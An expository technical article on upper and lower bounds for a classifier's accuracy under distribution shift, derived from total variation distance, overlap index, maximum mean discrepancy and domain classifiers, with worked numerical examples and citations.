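# Upper bounds on a classifier's accuracy under distribution shift from distances between training and test data

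## What does a distance between training and test data say about accuracy?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Developers train it on labeled examples and usually measure how often it is right on other examples from the same source. The data it is used on often differ from these examples. A hospital may buy a diagnostic model trained only on another hospital's records, and a driving system trained mostly on daytime footage also has to work at night. This difference is called distribution shift.

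Labels for new data are usually scarce because someone has to produce them, while unlabeled inputs accumulate without that work. One use of the unlabeled inputs is to measure how far the new data lie from the training data and infer the classifier's accuracy from that distance. Theorems support some inferences of this kind. Some give an upper bound, which the accuracy on the new data cannot exceed, and others give a lower bound, which it cannot fall below. Both types of theorem have requirements beyond the distance, and these requirements differ between the two.

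### The setting

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct label. The source distribution $D$ is the distribution of the pairs $(x, y)$ that a classifier $h$ was trained on, and the target distribution $D^*$ is the distribution of the pairs it is tested or used on. The classifier stays fixed throughout. Its accuracy on $D$ is the probability that $h(x) = y$ for a random pair from $D$, and its error is one minus its accuracy. A score on a finite test set only estimates these probabilities.

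*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) lists three basic kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the label probabilities for each input stay the same. In label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a clinic sees more flu in winter, but the flu patients have the same symptoms as in summer. In concept shift, the label for the same input changes. If a bank starts to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days instead of 90, some unchanged customer records get a new label.

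Comparing only inputs can miss concept shift. Suppose there are two labels, the inputs keep the same distribution, and every label flips. Any distance between the input distributions is then zero, but a classifier with accuracy 0.95 drops to 0.05. The basic theorem therefore concerns the joint distributions of inputs and labels.

### Accuracy as an average

Define a function $c(x, y)$ that is 1 when $h(x) = y$ and 0 when it does not. The accuracy of $h$ on $D$ is the average of $c$ over $D$:

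$$\mathrm{Acc}_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[c(x,y)].$$

The accuracy on $D^*$ is the average of the same function over $D^*$. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) starts from the same observation and lets the function take any value from 0 to 1. The general problem is then to find how far the average of a bounded function can move when one distribution replaces another.

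The total variation distance (TV) answers exactly that. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event $E$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D, D^*) = \sup_E |D(E) - D^*(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |f_D - f_{D^*}|,$$

where $f_D$ and $f_{D^*}$ are the probability densities. The two expressions agree because the event with the largest gap is the region where one density lies above the other. Both densities have total area 1, so the excess in that region equals the shortfall everywhere else, and each is half of the total difference. TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

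*Distributional Generalization* (2020) interprets TV more concretely, using tests that take a pair $(x, y)$ and accept it with some probability. TV is the largest difference between acceptance rates under $D$ and $D^*$ that any such test can achieve.

The overlap index $\eta$ measures the same thing from the other side. It is the area that lies under both density curves at once, $\eta = \int \min(f_D, f_{D^*})$. Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, trace the idea to the statisticians Gini and Livada and to Weitzman. Nielsen and Sun (2018), in *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures*, give a short proof of how it relates to TV. For any two numbers,

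$$\min(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

Put the two densities in place of $a$ and $b$ and integrate. The first term gives 1, the second gives TV, and so

$$\eta = 1 - \mathrm{TV}.$$

The overlap $\eta$ is one minus the TV distance, so an overlap of 0.7 is the same as a TV of 0.3. *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) defines domain shift as any case where $\eta$ is below 1.

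Overlap depends on the full shape of the two distributions. In *How do my distributions differ?*, Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026) compare a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 to a uniform distribution between 0 and 20. Both distributions have the same mean, so comparing only the means would show no difference. But the overlap estimated from 30 random observations of each is only 0.46 (the exact value for the two densities is about 0.43).

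### The inequality between accuracy and TV

The pairs that the classifier gets right form a set, and that set is itself an event. Its probability under $D$ is the accuracy on $D$, and its probability under $D^*$ is the accuracy on $D^*$. TV is the largest gap over all events, so the gap for this one cannot be larger:

$$|\mathrm{Acc}_D(h) - \mathrm{Acc}_{D^*}(h)| \le \mathrm{TV}(D, D^*).$$

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states a slightly more general lemma, for any function of input and label with values from 0 to 1, so it also covers classifiers that guess at random or earn partial credit.

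Published versions of the inequality differ by a factor of two, so a computed bound depends on how the version used defines TV. The slides of the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) show that the target loss is at most the source loss plus the maximum loss times TV, but they define TV without the factor ½, so their distance runs up to 2. Nguyen and colleagues keep the ½ in the definition but put twice the TV on the right-hand side. Both inequalities are true but looser than necessary. They count the probability that leaves some regions as well as the equal amount that arrives in others, although only one of these can be fully counted against the classifier. The version with twice the TV holds with equality only when there is no shift.

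The TV here is between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, but unlabeled data contain only the inputs. Under covariate shift, the joint TV equals the input TV, because each input has the same label probabilities in training and test, and these sum to one. Under label shift, the joint TV equals the TV between the training and test class proportions, by the same argument with input and label exchanged. In general, the joint TV is at least as large as the input TV, and the flipped-label example shows how much larger it can be.

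### Day and night

Suppose a classifier of street images is trained on 80% day images and 20% night images, then tested on an even split. Day images look the same and carry the same labels in both sets, and so do night images.

| | Share in training data | Share in test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Night | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The accuracy on the source distribution is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88. On the target distribution it is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.775. Accuracy falls by 10.5 percentage points, although the classifier is as good on any given image as before.

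The TV between the training and test distributions is 0.3. It is at least 0.3 because a night image has probability 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test. Nielsen and Sun show that the TV between two mixtures of the same parts is at most half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, which here is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

Suppose an auditor knows only that the source accuracy is 0.88 and the TV is 0.3. By the inequality, the target accuracy is between 0.58 and 1, since the upper bound of 1.18 exceeds the maximum possible accuracy. Every value in that range is possible. A TV of 0.3 means that the target distribution keeps 0.7 of the source's probability and replaces the other 0.3. If the classifier was right on everything removed and is wrong on everything added, its accuracy falls to 0.58. If the removed part contained all of its mistakes, which make up 0.12 of the source, and it is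 right on everything added, its accuracy rises to 1.

The range of possible test accuracies narrows if the auditor also learns that the shift only changes the proportions of day and night, even without knowing how accurate the classifier is on each. An overall training accuracy of 0.88 could come from perfect accuracy by day and 0.40 by night, which gives 0.70 at test, or from 0.85 by day and perfect accuracy by night, which gives 0.925. The interval is now 0.225 wide instead of 0.42, although the TV is still 0.3.

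### Why a large distance need not mean a loss

Suppose a classifier first rescales every image to the same average brightness. Its test images differ from its training images only in brightness, and every test image is darker than every training image. The two input distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1, the maximum. Rescaling makes the distributions identical, so accuracy doesn't change.

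The example shows where the inequality loses precision. Nielsen and Sun prove that TV never increases when one merges outcomes into coarser groups. If we merge all pairs $(x, y)$ into two groups, "right" and "wrong", the TV is exactly the size of the change in accuracy. Differences that this merging removes, such as brightness in the example, count toward the distance between the raw data but don't affect accuracy.

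Nguyen and colleagues give an exact formula for what does matter. Let $r(x,y)$ be the ratio of the target density to the source density, and assume that the target puts no probability where the source has none. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_D(h) - \mathrm{Acc}_{D^*}(h) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[(r - 1)(1 - c)\big].$$

The factor $1 - c$ is 1 on mistakes and 0 elsewhere, so the fall in accuracy depends only on how the shift reweights the classifier's mistakes. In the day and night example, mistakes on day images make up 0.04 of the source and have a ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, while mistakes on night images make up 0.08 and have a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The formula gives −0.375 × 0.04 + 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.105, the loss found above. Probability that moves among correctly classified inputs adds to TV but not to this sum.

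The sum can also be negative, and then accuracy rises. Suppose the two mixtures are swapped, so that a classifier with the same accuracy on each type of image is trained on the even split and tested on 80% day images. Its accuracy rises from 0.775 to 0.88, but the distance is still 0.3 because TV is symmetric.

Accuracy can rise like this on real data. Nguyen and colleagues tested TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables that classifies the rows of a new table without further training. Across 14 shifts, its accuracy rose in two cases and fell in twelve, though five of the falls were under 4.8 percentage points, which they treat as sampling noise. When the labeled examples were census records of men and the test data were records of women, accuracy in predicting high income rose from 0.820 to 0.914. A smaller share of women than men had high incomes in those 1994 records,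 so predicting "low income" was more often correct. On hospital records, moving from emergency to elective admissions raised accuracy from 0.886 to 0.909, even though several standard shift detectors distinguished the two kinds of admission perfectly.

The worst case was a forest dataset. The labeled examples came from plots between 2,000 and 2,500 meters, the test data came from plots above 3,000 meters, and accuracy at predicting the type of forest fell from 0.904 to 0.069. Elevation is one of the inputs, so the two distributions do not overlap and TV is 1, its maximum. TV is also 1 for the census records if the column for sex is among the inputs, but accuracy there rose by 9 percentage points.

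### Two directions of bound

With source accuracy $a$ and TV equal to $t$, the inequality implies that target accuracy is at most $a + t$ and at least $a - t$. Someone who wants to show that a model is unfit for a task, such as a reviewer who objects to its use in a new hospital, needs the upper bound. Someone who has to approve the model needs the lower bound, which guarantees a minimum accuracy. An upper bound of 0.9 doesn't rule out an accuracy of 0.1, and a lower bound of 0.6 doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A bound is vacuous if it holds whatever the classifier does, like the upper bound of 1.18 in the day and night example.

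Most work on accuracy under shift aims to prove guarantees. For example, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* bounds how much the accuracy of a specially smoothed model can change when the Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted distributions stays below a set value. This distance is roughly how far, on average, probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

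The TV inequality is almost useless to the reviewer who objects. Its upper limit $a + t$ is never below the source accuracy, so it cannot show that the shift reduced accuracy, and it gets weaker as the distance grows. The upper bound of Fu and colleagues falls as the distance grows, as the reviewer wants, but using it also requires knowing $q$, the classifier's accuracy on the shifted part, which is the portion of the target distribution that the source does not cover. Their main illustration is a network with a backdoor, which an attacker has trained to misclassify any image that carries a certain trigger, so $q$ is close to 0.

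The two directions also require opposite bounds on TV. An upper bound on accuracy of Fu and colleagues' type needs a limit on the overlap, and a proof that TV is at least $L$ limits it to at most $U = 1 - L$. Samples can provide that proof by revealing one event, or one function with values between 0 and 1, whose averages under the two distributions clearly differ. The guarantee $a - t$ requires a proof that TV is at most $t$, which can't come from a single event because the difference may be larger on an event that nobody has checked.

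## How can averages computed from samples show that two distributions differ?

A single function $g$ of the input, with values between 0 and 1, can prove a lower bound on TV. Such a test function might be 1 for dark images and 0 for all others, or it might be an image's average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Every test function satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(D, D^*) \ge \big|\mathbb{E}_D[g] - \mathbb{E}_{D^*}[g]\big|.$$

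To see why, suppose the average under $D$ is larger (otherwise swap $D$ and $D^*$). The gap is $\int g\,(f_D - f_{D^*})$. Leaving out the region where $f_D$ is below $f_{D^*}$ does not decrease this integral, because the integrand is never positive there. On the remaining region $g$ is at most 1, so the gap is at most the area by which $f_D$ exceeds $f_{D^*}$, which is the TV.

Since $\eta = 1 - \mathrm{TV}$, each test function also limits the overlap:

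$$\eta(D, D^*) \le 1 - \big|\mathbb{E}_D[g] - \mathbb{E}_{D^*}[g]\big|.$$

A badly chosen $g$ gives a valid but weak bound. The best $g$ is 1 wherever $f_D$ exceeds $f_{D^*}$ and 0 elsewhere, and its gap equals the TV. In practice nobody knows that region, so the methods below use different ways to find a function close to the best one.

Test functions must take values between 0 and 1, but subtracting the lower end and dividing by $w$ turns any function whose values lie in an interval of width $w$ into a test function. The original function's gap divided by $w$ is therefore a lower bound on TV. Labels are also unnecessary, because the joint TV is never below the input TV, so an upper bound on overlap computed from unlabeled inputs also holds for the joint distributions.

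### Two densities with a known overlap

Suppose source inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 with density $2(1-x)$, and target inputs have density $2x$, so source inputs tend to be smaller than target inputs. The two densities cross at $x = 1/2$, and the region under both is a triangle with base 1 and height 1, so the overlap is 0.5.

The best test function marks the inputs with $x \le 1/2$. They have probability 0.75 in the source and 0.25 in the target, so the overlap is exactly $1 - (0.75 - 0.25) = 0.5$. Marking $x \le 0.1$ instead gives probabilities of 0.19 and 0.01, and the weaker bound that the overlap is at most 0.82. The input can also serve as a test function, since it lies between 0 and 1. Its averages are 1/3 and 2/3, so the overlap is at most 0.667.

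### A bound from means and balls

Fu and colleagues combine the difference between two means with test functions that mark balls around the origin. Their only assumption is that all inputs lie in a bounded set $B$. Let $r_B$ be the largest norm (distance from the origin) of any point in $B$. Choose a ball $A$ of radius $r_A$, and let $g$ be 1 inside it and 0 outside. Write $\mu_D$ and $\mu_{D^*}$ for the two means, and split the TV into the part that arises inside the ball and the part that arises outside:

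$$\delta_A = \tfrac12\int_A |f_D - f_{D^*}|, \qquad \delta_{A^c} = \tfrac12\int_{B\setminus A} |f_D - f_{D^*}|, \qquad \delta_A + \delta_{A^c} = 1 - \eta.$$

The proof starts from the means. Their difference is $\int x\,(f_D - f_{D^*})\,dx$, and the norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm:

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_{D^*}\| \le \int_B \|x\|\,|f_D - f_{D^*}|\,dx.$$

Inside the ball $\|x\|$ is at most $r_A$, and outside it is at most $r_B$. Hence

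$$\|\mu_D - \mu_{D^*}\| \le 2r_A\,\delta_A + 2r_B\,\delta_{A^c} = 2r_A\,\delta_A + 2r_B\,(1 - \eta - \delta_A).$$

Solving for the overlap gives

$$\eta \le 1 - \frac{\|\mu_D - \mu_{D^*}\|}{2r_B} - \frac{r_B - r_A}{r_B}\,\delta_A.$$

The quantity $\delta_A$ still depends on the unknown densities. But $\int_A |f_D - f_{D^*}|$ is at least the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to $A$, and these probabilities are the averages of $g$. So $\delta_A$ is at least half the gap in $g$. The inequality holds for every ball, which allows a maximum over balls:

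$$\eta \le 1 - \frac{\|\mu_D - \mu_{D^*}\|}{2r_B} - \max_g \frac{r_B - r_A}{2r_B}\,\big|\mathbb{E}_D[g] - \mathbb{E}_{D^*}[g]\big|.$$

Every term on the right-hand side except $r_B$ is either an average or a radius that the user picks. Fu and colleagues use the Euclidean norm but note that other norms also work.

The ball term adds to the mean term because probability near the origin contributes little to a mean. A difference between the distributions inside a small ball around the origin cannot account for a large gap between their means, so the distributions must also differ outside the ball when the gap is large.

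In the two-density example $r_B$ is 1 and the means differ by 1/3. The mean term alone gives $1 - 1/6 = 0.833$. The ball of radius $r$ contains the inputs with $x \le r$, whose probability is $2r - r^2$ in the source and $r^2$ in the target. The ball term is therefore

$$\frac{1-r}{2}\,(2r - 2r^2) = r(1-r)^2.$$

It is largest at $r = 1/3$, where it equals 4/27, or about 0.148. The combined bound is then 0.685, still well above the true overlap of 0.5.

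The best test function from before, which marks $x \le 1/2$, is one of these balls. Used alone, it gives a bound of 0.5, but in the combined formula it gives a weaker bound of 0.708. The formula multiplies the ball's gap by $(r_B - r_A)/(2r_B)$, which is at most one half. When the ball is used alone, the full gap counts, because any excess of source probability inside the ball comes with an equal shortfall outside.

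The combined formula gives a tighter bound than a ball used alone only when the mean term is more than half of the ball's gap. For example, suppose the source puts half its probability at −1 and half at 0, and the target puts everything at 1. The means are 1.5 apart, so the mean term alone limits the overlap to 0.25. The ball of radius 0, which contains only the origin, limits it to 0.5. The combined formula gives $1 - 0.75 - 0.25 = 0$, which is the true overlap. It therefore makes sense to compute the combined bound and the bound from each ball alone, and keep the smallest.

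### What means and balls miss

Comparing means does not detect a difference in spread. If the source is uniform between −1 and 1 and the target is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, both means are 0, but the true overlap is 0.5. The ball of radius 1/2 holds half of the source and all of the target, so the ball alone gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5 on the overlap, while the combined formula gives 0.875 at best. The test function $x^2$ also shows the difference. It averages 1/3 under the source and 1/12 under the target, which limits the overlap to 0.75.

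Balls around the origin cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of norms unchanged. For example, if one distribution lies mostly to the right of the origin and the other is its mirror image, mostly to the left, every ball around the origin has the same probability under both. Their means differ, so the mean term still detects the shift.

Some shifts go undetected by both terms. Suppose source inputs are the points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ with equal probability, and target inputs are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ with equal probability. The distributions have no point in common, so their overlap is 0. But both means are at the origin and all four points have norm 1, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1 on the overlap, which holds for any two distributions. Using the sum or the maximum of the absolute coordinates as the norm does not help, since all four points still have norm 1.

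### Centring the data

Subtracting the same vector $c$ from every input changes neither the overlap nor the difference between the means, but $r_B$ becomes the largest distance of any input from $c$. Centring the data therefore strengthens the mean term. For images with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $r_B$ is $\sqrt d$ when measured from the all-black image and $\sqrt d/2$ when measured from the gray image whose pixel values are all 1/2, so moving the origin from black to gray doubles the mean term.

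In the two-density example, subtracting 1/2 reduces $r_B$ from 1 to 1/2, and the mean term alone then gives 0.667 instead of 0.833. This equals the bound from $g(x) = x$, because the mean term in one dimension is a linear test function, and centring removes the part of its assumed range that no input can reach. However, the ball term disappears, because the two densities are mirror images around 1/2 and so give equal probability to any interval centred there. The resulting bound is still lower than the 0.685 from the combined formula without centring. In other cases it may not be, and one can compute the bound from several origins.

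$r_B$ has to hold for every possible input. Fu and colleagues suggest that a reasonable approximation is enough, but the largest norm in a sample can be too small, which can make the bound on overlap false. For pixels, the true range is known. For other features, we can move every point outside a chosen ball to the nearest point on its surface before computing anything. This is safe because applying the same function to both sets of inputs never increases their TV. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) relies on the same fact.

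### Variances in place of a known range

A single extreme value that hardly ever occurs can make $r_B$ large and the mean term small. Nishiyama (2022), in *Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance Given Means and Variances*, replaces the range with the standard deviations $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_{D^*}$. In one dimension, if the means differ by $a \neq 0$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(D, D^*) \ge \frac{a^2}{(\sigma_D + \sigma_{D^*})^2 + a^2}.$$

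For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2, this gives a TV of at least 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, while the true value is 0.683. Fu and colleagues' bound does not apply here because normal distributions are unbounded.

No better formula is possible from means and variances alone. Suppose one distribution puts half its probability at −1 and half at 1, and the other puts half at 1 and half at 3. Their means and variances match those of the two normal distributions, and their TV is exactly 0.5. In the two-density example, both variances are 1/18, and the formula gives a TV of at least 1/3, the same bound that the centered mean gives.

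Nishiyama also gives a version for inputs with several coordinates, and its proof is short. Move the origin to the midpoint of the two means, so that they lie at $a/2$ and $-a/2$. For coordinate $k$, the gap $|a_k|$ is at most $\int |f_D - f_{D^*}|\,|x_k|$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with $|f_D - f_{D^*}| \le f_D + f_{D^*}$, gives

$$a_k^2 \le \int |f_D - f_{D^*}| \int (f_D + f_{D^*})\,x_k^2 = 2\,\mathrm{TV}\,\Big(\sigma_{D,k}^2 + \sigma_{D^*,k}^2 + \frac{a_k^2}{2}\Big).$$

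Adding this up over all coordinates and solving for TV yields

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge \frac{\|a\|^2}{2(V_D + V_{D^*}) + \|a\|^2},$$

where $V_D$ and $V_{D^*}$ are the sums of the coordinate variances.

When the means are equal, a difference in variances, however large, does not bound the TV away from zero. Moving a probability of 0.001 to equally distant points on both sides of the mean can make the variance arbitrarily large, while the TV stays at or below 0.001. This cannot happen when the range is known, which is why $x^2$ worked as a test function for the two uniform distributions.

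### Mean embeddings and the maximum mean discrepancy

Using $x^2$ compares the means of a transformed input. More generally, one can map each input to a list of features $\phi(x)$, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, and compare the average lists. The average $\mu_D = \mathbb{E}_D[\phi(x)]$ is called the mean embedding of the distribution $D$. A richer list captures more kinds of difference between distributions.

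A kernel allows this with infinitely many features. It is a function $k(x, x')$ that equals the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$, so one can compute with it without ever listing the features. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Each kernel generates a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This is a space of functions $f$ that are weighted combinations of the features, and their norm $\|f\|$ grows as they vary more sharply.

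The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap in averages that any function with norm at most 1 achieves. For a bounded kernel the mean embedding always exists, as Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out, and the average of $f$ is then its inner product with the mean embedding. The best function points along the difference between the two embeddings. So

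$$\mathrm{MMD}(D,D^*) = \sup_{\|f\|\le 1}\big|\mathbb{E}_D[f] - \mathbb{E}_{D^*}[f]\big| = \|\mu_D - \mu_{D^*}\|.$$

The review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) places MMD in a family of distances, each of which is the largest gap in averages over some class of functions. Taking all functions between −1 and 1 gives twice the TV. The review also writes MMD in terms of the kernel alone. With $X, X'$ drawn independently from the source and $Y, Y'$ from the target,

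$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the sum of the average similarities within each distribution, minus twice the average similarity between them, where a kernel measures similarity. We can estimate all three averages from samples. If the kernel is the inner product of the inputs, MMD is the ordinary distance between the two distributions' means.

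With a Gaussian kernel of any width, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is therefore positive in the four-point example, where neither means nor balls revealed a difference. For $\sigma = 1$, the MMD is $1 - e^{-1} = 0.632$.

### From MMD to TV

An MMD has no direct meaning as a probability, so it needs a conversion. The simplest one uses the range of the functions. If $k(x,x)$ never exceeds $K$, a function with norm at most 1 has values between $-\sqrt K$ and $\sqrt K$. The width of that interval is $2\sqrt K$, and the rule for rescaled test functions gives

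$$\mathrm{MMD} \le 2\sqrt K\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

*Total robustness in Bayesian Nonlinear Regression* (2025) proves it this way for any bounded kernel.

For kernels that are never negative, such as the Gaussian, the constant improves to $\sqrt{2K}$. Let $t$ be the TV. The region where the source density is higher has an excess of area $t$, and the other region has a shortfall of the same area. Divide both by $t$ to get two probability distributions, $P_+$ for the excess and $P_-$ for the shortfall. Then $f_D - f_{D^*}$ is $t$ times the difference between their densities, and the same holds for the embeddings:

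$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = t^2\,\|\mu_{P_+} - \mu_{P_-}\|^2 = t^2\big(\|\mu_{P_+}\|^2 + \|\mu_{P_-}\|^2 - 2\langle \mu_{P_+}, \mu_{P_-}\rangle\big).$$

The first two terms in the bracket are average similarities within $P_+$ and within $P_-$, and neither can exceed $K$. The inner product is an average similarity between the two distributions, which is at least 0 because the kernel is never negative. The bracket is thus at most $2K$, and

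$$\mathrm{MMD} \le \sqrt{2K}\,\mathrm{TV}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta \le 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MMD}}{\sqrt{2K}}.$$

The sharper constant appears in research on differential privacy, a standard that limits how much the distribution of a program's output may change when one person's data change. To refute a claim of differential privacy, an auditor has to prove that two output distributions are too far apart, which again requires a lower bound on TV. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) states the result for kernels with values between 0 and 1. The right-hand side of its inequality is $\sqrt2$ times the largest TV that the two privacy parameters permit.

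For the Gaussian kernel $K = 1$, so the four points have a TV of at least 0.632/√2 = 0.447 and an overlap of at most 0.553. With the two densities, the result depends strongly on the width of the kernel:

| Width σ | MMD | Lower bound on TV | Upper bound on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.219 | 0.781 |
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.362 | 0.638 |
| 0.25 | 0.614 | 0.434 | 0.566 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.357 | 0.643 |

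A wide kernel treats all inputs between 0 and 1 as nearly alike. A narrow kernel treats even inputs from the same region as different, which lowers the average similarity within $P_+$ and within $P_-$. The inequality assumes these averages are as high as $K$, so it is less accurate when the excess is spread out.

A simple kernel shows how large this loss can be. Suppose inputs fall into a finite number of groups, and the kernel is 1 for two inputs from the same group and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then the Euclidean distance between the two lists of group shares. For the shift from 80% to 50% day images, it is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.424$, and dividing by $\sqrt 2$ gives the true TV of 0.3. If the same TV is spread evenly over 8 groups, with four shares rising by 0.075 and four falling by 0.075, the bound drops to 0.15. With 32 groups it is 0.075, a quarter of the true value. *Certifying Whether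 to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses this kernel on forest records sorted into 8 or 32 groups when deciding whether an update to a classifier is safe.

Real data can show a similar gap. In *Picture the Epsilon*, Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) used a face recognition network to turn each image from two face generators into a list of 512 numbers, then compared one person's images with another's. In the median pair, MMD/2 was between about 0.11 and 0.23, depending on the generator, the dataset and the network. Yet a simple classifier could tell the two people apart almost perfectly in many of these pairs. The TV estimated from the classifier was on average 4.4 to 7.5 times as large as MMD/2. Dividing MMD by $\sqrt 2$ instead of 2 would reduce this ratio to between 3.1 and 5.3. These figures are sample estimates without a margin for error, so they show the size of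 the gap but are not proven bounds.

The function that achieves the MMD, which González and colleagues call the witness function, can recover much of what the conversion loses. It is larger where the source is more common, as far as the kernel can resolve. Marking the inputs where it is positive gives a test function, and one can directly measure the gap between that function's source and target averages. For the two densities, the witness of any Gaussian kernel is positive exactly when $x < 1/2$, so even the width that gave 0.781 now gives the true overlap of 0.5. For the four points, the witness is positive on the two source points and negative on the two target points, so the bound on overlap falls from 0.553 to 0.

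### A classifier as the test function

Marking the inputs where a function is positive already amounts to classifying them as source or target. A domain classifier learns this distinction from examples. Label source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, train any classifier on the mixture, and let $g$ be 1 when it predicts "target". Write $A_0$ for its accuracy on source inputs and $A_1$ for its accuracy on target inputs. The average of $g$ is $A_1$ under the target and $1 - A_0$ under the source, so

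$$\mathrm{TV} \ge A_0 + A_1 - 1 = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1,$$

where balanced accuracy is the mean of $A_0$ and $A_1$. A domain classifier that is right 90% of the time on each side proves that the overlap is at most 0.2. It can be any kind of model, and nobody has to know how it works or assume that it is well trained.

Ordinary accuracy does not work in this formula when the two samples differ in size. If 90% of the examples come from the source, a classifier that always predicts "source" is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is no evidence that the two distributions differ.

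Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, derive the same inequality from the error of a domain classifier. When source and target inputs are equally common, the lowest possible error is half the overlap, $(1 - \mathrm{TV})/2$. Every classifier has at least this error, so TV is at least one minus twice the classifier's error. For the two densities, the best classifier answers "target" when $x > 1/2$. It is wrong a quarter of the time, which gives $1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, equal to the TV.

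The same paper derives the best domain classifier for two normal distributions. It compares a quadratic function of the input with zero, so a logistic regression on the coordinates, their squares and their products can learn it. If the two distributions have the same covariances, the quadratic terms cancel and a linear classifier suffices. For the normal distributions with means 0 and 2, the best classifier splits the inputs at 1, is right 84.1% of the time on each side, and recovers the whole TV of 0.683. Nishiyama's formula gives a lower bound of only 0.5 for this pair, because it has to hold for every pair of distributions with those means and variances, not just normal ones.

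Most domain classifiers give each sample a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the cutoff above which a sample is labeled "target". *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025), which introduces a way to compare generated graphs with real ones, picks the cutoff that maximizes $A_0 + A_1 - 1$ on the training data. The best cutoff for the ideal score on balanced data is 1/2, but Michel and Näf show that 1/2 can fail badly with a learned score.

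In their example, the source is a standard normal distribution in 12 dimensions. The target is the same except that 1% of its inputs come from a normal distribution shifted by 3 in two of the coordinates. The TV between them is about 0.0097. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and tested it on 10,000 inputs from each distribution. With a cutoff of 0.5, it correctly classified 5,121 source inputs and 4,850 target inputs, slightly worse than guessing. With a cutoff of 0.7, it classified almost everything as source, but marked 75 target inputs and only 13 source inputs as target, so the fractions marked as target differ by 0.0062.

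A gap between sample averages can arise by chance, so Michel and Näf construct high-probability lower bounds, which are estimates that exceed the true TV with probability at most a chosen $\alpha$. For a cutoff fixed in advance, their bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error from $A_0 + A_1 - 1$. A second method searches over all cutoffs and adjusts for the search. Both methods need separate data for training and testing the classifier, and their probability guarantees are approximate for finite samples. On the 12-dimensional example, the bound with the cutoff fixed at 0.5 is 0, while the second method gives 0.0022 and so detects the shift. The corresponding upper bound on overlap is 0.9978, and the true overlap is 0.9903.

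## What else must be known before a distance limits accuracy from above?

A proven limit $U$ on the overlap caps how much of the target distribution can coincide with the source, but not how often the classifier is right on the rest. A classifier can be equally accurate on two distributions that don't overlap. An upper bound on accuracy therefore needs a second fact, which can be the classifier's accuracy on the part of the target that the source does not cover or the class proportions in the target.

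### Splitting the target distribution

Assume covariate shift for now, so each input has the same label probabilities in source and target. At any input, the target density is the sum of $\min(f_D, f_{D^*})$, which the source density matches, and whatever is left over. The matched piece has total area $\eta$. Call it the shared part. The leftover has area $1-\eta$, which is the TV, and forms the shifted part. If the classifier has accuracy $s$ on the shared part and $q$ on the shifted part, then

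$$\mathrm{Acc}_{D^*} = \eta\,s + (1-\eta)\,q.$$

This is exact for every classifier.

The shifted part can consist entirely of the kinds of images the classifier saw in training. When the share of night images rises from 20% to 50%, the shared part consists of 0.5 day and 0.2 night, and the shifted part is the extra 0.3 of night images. The classifier's accuracy is (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60)/0.7 = 0.85 on the shared part and $q$ = 0.60 on the shifted part. The identity gives 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.775, the target accuracy found earlier.

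Fu and colleagues get their accuracy theorem by putting the source accuracy $p$ in place of $s$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{D^*} = p\,\eta + q\,(1-\eta) = (p-q)\,\eta + q \le (p-q)\,U + q.$$

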